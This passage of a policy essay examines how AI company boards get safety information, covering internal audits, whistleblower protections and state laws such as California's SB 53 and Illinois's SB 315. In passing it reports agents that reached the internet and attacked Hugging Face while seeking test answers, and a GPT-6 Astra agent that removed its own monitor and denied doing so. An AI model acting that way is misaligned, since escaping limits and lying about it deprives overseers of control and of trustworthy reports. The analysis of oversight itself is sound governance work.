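| Meta | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

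The reporting scores should be read with care because they also count reports to managers. OpenAI earned much of its 75 per cent for reporting to its Safety Advisory Group, which is not a board committee. Amazon earned its 50 per cent for promising to tell a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and lawyers when a model crosses a threshold. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, sends results to a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of managers. Anthropic, by contrast, promised to share its managers' decisions with both its board and its trust.

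The internal audit scores are low even for companies that probably have internal auditors. Internal audit teams are standard at listed companies, so Meta's zero probably means that its framework gives them no role in AI risk. Microsoft scored highest because it subjects its framework to independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors assess the risks or only check that staff follow procedure.

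Anthropic's scores are for a policy it has since replaced, and SaferAI, the assessors' organisation, helped write G42's framework. Even so, a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance practice would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent. This gap, the widest such gap in the assessment, suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

Later, Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee and the two companies promised to embed outside evaluators. Both steps could help directors, but neither creates an audit team, and even an expert committee member needs someone to search the records.

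### Three objections

Internal auditors are employees, and may want to be promoted, to see the share price rise or to avoid conflict. Having the board control their pay and dismissal would weaken these incentives, as would paying them without company shares or bonuses tied to launches. Outside auditors can provide another check. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes third-party audits of companies' internal use of models, their security and how they make safety decisions. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that the executives being audited should not choose the auditors.

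Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. An auditor without AI training can still count test runs, compare dates and notice when a dissent has been left out of a report. Judging whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities requires a specialist, who could join for that part of the audit.

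The boards of Wells Fargo and JPMorgan received misleading figures even though both banks had internal auditors. Wells Fargo's auditors checked whether the bank caught staff who cheated, but not why so many did. An AI company could make the same mistake by asking auditors only whether staff completed the required tests. Its board should also have them compare the figures in board papers with the original records. At Wells Fargo, that would probably have exposed the dismissals missing from the board papers, but the directors would still have had to act on the discovery.

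### What directors can do themselves

Directors can meet safety staff without executives present, and do not need to wait for an audit team to do so. They should hold these meetings on a fixed schedule, because if meetings happen only when something is wrong, everyone will know that whoever attends has complained. Directors can choose some of the staff at random from those who ran recent tests, so that managers do not select every attendee. They could ask each person which result worried them most and whether it appeared in the board's papers.

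A board can also hire its own technical adviser who has no shares in the company and no prospect of a job there. The adviser could read the raw results before each major release and tell directors which questions to ask. One person cannot check everything. Executives may also object to another outsider seeing secrets, but the adviser can work under the same security restrictions as an auditor.

Executives may volunteer less information when directors scrutinize them more closely, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts. Directors can limit the damage by arranging access to test records, staff and the adviser before they need it. If directors first ask for access days before a launch, executives can plausibly reply that there is no time.

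## Laws and agreements that open other routes for information

Companies can choose whether to set up an audit team or private meetings between staff and directors, but some laws now remove part of that choice. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to pass certain staff complaints to their directors every quarter, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Staff at AI companies began asking for such protection in 2024, after a dispute over the promises OpenAI required from departing staff.

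### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to, and that the clause embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI this power. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the clause. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made them the same promise in return.

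The agreements mainly restricted public criticism, but they could also keep information from a board. Former employees cannot be fired, which is partly why Ed Pierson could write to Boeing's directors after he retired. However, former employees whose savings depend on staying silent are unlikely to write to a director if the letter might count as criticism.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. The thirteen asked AI companies to stop banning criticism by former staff and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. They also asked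 companies to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to punish anyone who went public after the official process had failed.

### What California's SB 53 gives staff

The letter was not binding, but California adopted a version of its anonymous channel in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its strictest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, though others have probably met them since by training larger models.

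SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered job who has the power to investigate. A director probably counts as someone with that authority, so a covered employee who wrote to the board today would have more protection than Aschenbrenner had.

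Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. Every month, the company must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

In Delaware, a complaint that reaches directors in writing may also count as a red flag. But SB 53's quarterly rule covers only complaints made through the channel. When two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to complain about poor monitoring, SB 53 did not require the executives to forward the emails to the board. The rule also lists only officers and directors as recipients, so Anthropic's trustees would have to get such complaints from the directors or under the company's own policy.

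The quarterly rule could leave directors waiting as long as three months for news of a dangerous test. If someone at OpenAI had used the channel in late May 2026 to report that agents had reached the internet, the company could have followed the rule and still not told its directors until after the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban is not limited to public statements, but it applies to statements by the developer, and a court might decide that a manager's private memo to the board is not a statement by the developer. In that case, the company would not face a penalty under the ban if the memo misled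 its directors.

### The risks and workers SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a warning of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, and that an attack directed by a person does not count at any scale. Few people can estimate how many would die in an accident that has never happened, so a cautious employee may decide that the law does not cover her.

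The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still. It requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nobody has shown that it caused $1 billion in damage. It might qualify as deception, but OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers were not trying to deceive it. A GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor and then denied doing so, which fits the definition better.

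SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. The roughly 50,000 people who talked to Anthropic's models without working biological filters were contractors, so the law would not have protected any of them who noticed the problem and reported it. Earlier drafts protected contractors. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of that protection among late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

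California's general whistleblower law protects employees outside safety work who report a suspected breach of any law, including SB 53, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but LawAI notes that protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a stricter test. An employee whose name leaked after an honest but poorly supported report might therefore have no claim under SB 53.

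### Three dismissals that the law may not reach

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, dispute the company's reasons. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

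OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

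Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 may not help them much. The law does not protect what they told METR, which is neither a public authority nor their supervisor. It could protect Korbak's internal warnings if he reasonably believed that they revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. He would first have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI says its reasons were proper, but it would then need clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

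After losing their jobs, the researchers addressed an open letter to OpenAI's directors and its Safety and Security Committee, among others, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi thought the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking up, whatever the truth turned out to be.

### Protection in Europe and a bill in Washington

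Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former workers. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation over a report, which LawAI considers important in places where both partners often work in AI. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also report directly to the authorities, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened a tool for reporting anonymously to its AI Office.

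The directive protects reports of breaches, so it offers little protection to a worker who fears something the AI Act permits. Its remedies also come from member states' employment laws, which may not help an engineer fired by a Californian company in San Francisco.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. A whistleblower could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide in time, go to federal court. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by December 2026. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so it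 is unclear which one would act on a warning.

### What companies must report

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale accidents or help with weapons. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

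Gomez and colleagues explain that the safety chapter requires a signatory to record who is responsible for checking whether its systemic risk processes work, and to report the results to its management body or an equivalent such as the board. A signatory's directors should therefore get the kind of report that Boeing's directors never requested. But the code lets the company choose who does the checking, and managers could still write a favourable account of their own work. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

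New York's RAISE Act focuses on what companies tell the state and the public. The legislature amended it in 2026 to resemble SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) finds the New York, California and Illinois laws very similar apart from Illinois's audits. All three require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and send assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to the state. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. But New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

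These duties could help directors even though they have no right to receive any of the reports. To meet a 72-hour deadline, a company needs a quick way for the engineer who notices an incident to alert the person who notifies the state, and it could easily alert the board at the same time. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries would cover models that briefings tied to releases miss. A director could ask for a copy of each one and compare it with what managers had told the board.

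### Outside audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 became the first state law to require audits of large AI developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, the same as California's.

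The Illinois law also requires a channel for staff to report anonymously, monthly updates to the person reporting, and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as going beyond California law.

SB 813, one of two further California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, which requires the state to publish its criteria by 2028 but does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. A company may pay market rates for its assessment, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early draft under which courts in some lawsuits would have presumed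 that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can take an audit into account but need not treat it as conclusive. Without the presumption, developers lose a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also one of the main reasons to volunteer for assessment.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may check AI controls needed for compliance with California law. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the past year. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job there afterwards still has a reason to be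 lenient.

The most useful rule for a board requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available. A director who reads that the auditor never saw the logs of abandoned tests can ask who refused to provide them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies can ignore it without legal penalty. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Semafor report that Zuckerberg circulated the first version before the meeting. He later called it "a start". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

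The accord's usefulness depends on the missing details. A board committee adds little at OpenAI, which already has one. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace the members of a new committee unless they had the same protection as members of the company's privacy committee.

The table compares the four arrangements for outside checks.

| Measure | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who receives the findings | What follows a breach |
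|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer, subject to rules on conflicts of interest | Evidence of compliance and internal controls, under access rules in the Act | The developer, with rules on publication | Probably civil penalties like those in the similar California and New York laws |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | A developer that volunteers | No right of access, so whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer; the state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | The state can suspend or end the auditor's designation |
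| California AB 1405, register from 2029 | Normally the audited company | No right of access, but the auditor must report material gaps | The audited company | The state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case for enforcement |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Apparently each company | Left to the companies | Presumably the company and its board committee | No legal penalty |

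None of the four clearly requires an auditor to report directly to the board. Illinois's publication rules partly make up for this, because directors can read a published report without asking anyone. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that the Act regulates access, reporting and publication. At a company that signs an ordinary contract under SB 813 or AB 1405, the board should insist that the auditor send the full report to directors and managers at the same time.

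### Which reporting failures these rules could catch

The next table tests the three kinds of route against the five ways a report can fail.

| Failure | Staff reports | Duties to publish or notify | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | A witness can contradict it | SB 53 bans it, though perhaps not in papers written only for the board | The auditor can compare a claim with the records |
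| Omission | Useful if someone knows what is missing | Directors can compare state filings with board papers | AB 1405 requires the auditor to list gaps in the evidence |
| Delay | Directors may wait three months | States get fast notice, but only of serious incidents | A yearly audit comes too late |
| Flattering measure | Someone who ran the test can explain the choice | SB 53 requires a published reason for major changes to a framework | Depends on whether the auditor questions the test |
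| Test never run | Hard to notice without knowing the test plan | A promised test becomes a legal duty | The auditor can compare promised tests with completed ones |

The laws offer the greatest advantage over voluntary promises when a company skips a test. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before each release, skipping that test breaks the law, and an auditor can detect the omission by checking the schedule. But the company writes its own framework, so it can avoid the duty by promising little, or by promising to evaluate "cyber capabilities" without naming specific tests, so that no one could later show it had skipped one.

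A flattering measure is harder to catch. If a framework promised only that the company would run a network test, a compliance auditor would find that it had, even if the team had halved the time limit to get a better result. To find the problem, someone would have to ask why the limit changed. An organisation that assesses the danger itself, as SB 813 envisages, might ask, but only at companies that volunteer.

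Delay is the main weakness of all these arrangements. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could notice a problem within days, but an Illinois auditor may arrive months after it. No state law listed here requires a company to tell its directors about an incident as quickly as it must tell the state.

### Objections and replies

Employees may not trust these protections. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which LawAI calls meagre for businesses with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is the stronger deterrent. The employee can recover legal fees and ask a judge for a quick order against the company, and the judge must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise speak up. Still, a researcher who wins her case after two years will have spent that time away from the models she was worried about.

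Companies fear that broader reporting will leak secrets to rivals or to people planning attacks. The laws mostly direct reports to officials and people inside the company, not to journalists, and California exempts staff reports from public records requests. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. But the narrow list of recipients also excludes METR, the organisation best placed to understand some of the warnings.

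Audits cost money and distract engineers. The revenue threshold in Illinois limits the expense to companies that can afford it, and SB 813 requires the state to accept existing audits that meet similar requirements. The burden would be harder to defend if several states each demanded their own audit and none of the audits examined raw test results.

The most serious objection to the audit laws is that auditors depend on the companies they audit for future work. An auditor whose fee does not depend on this year's result may still want the same client next year. Illinois and California have rules against conflicts of interest but let the company choose its auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment there. Registration and publication may discourage blatant leniency, since an auditor who misses a problem that later becomes public could lose other clients. That threat is weak when few organisations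 have the necessary skills, because a company may have no other auditor to hire.

New duties may also make people write less down. If a candid memo can reach a state investigator, a lawyer may tell engineers to discuss doubts by telephone, much as Meta's lawyers reportedly told researchers to make their findings vaguer. The directors would then lose information too. SB 53 gives companies some incentive to keep records, because a company accused of making a misleading statement can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Records of honest disagreements and the reasons for the final decision would help it do so. The incentive would be stronger if regulators treated missing records as suspicious.

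### Use and enforcement by December 2026

SB 53 had been in force for almost a year by December 2026, but no public source reports a penalty under it or a court ruling on its protection for staff. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. His subpoena to OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into several developers may uncover internal warnings, but neither has produced a public finding about what directors heard. According to Duball, OpenAI had by 30 September notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. It is not known how many of those notices OpenAI's directors saw.

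The Illinois and New York laws do not take effect until January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, gives the same starting month for SB 813. California's first annual summaries of incidents and staff reports are also due from January 2027, with figures combined and names left out. The staff summary will count only reports that reached the attorney general, so a company's own officers and directors may be the only people who know how many employees used its internal channel.
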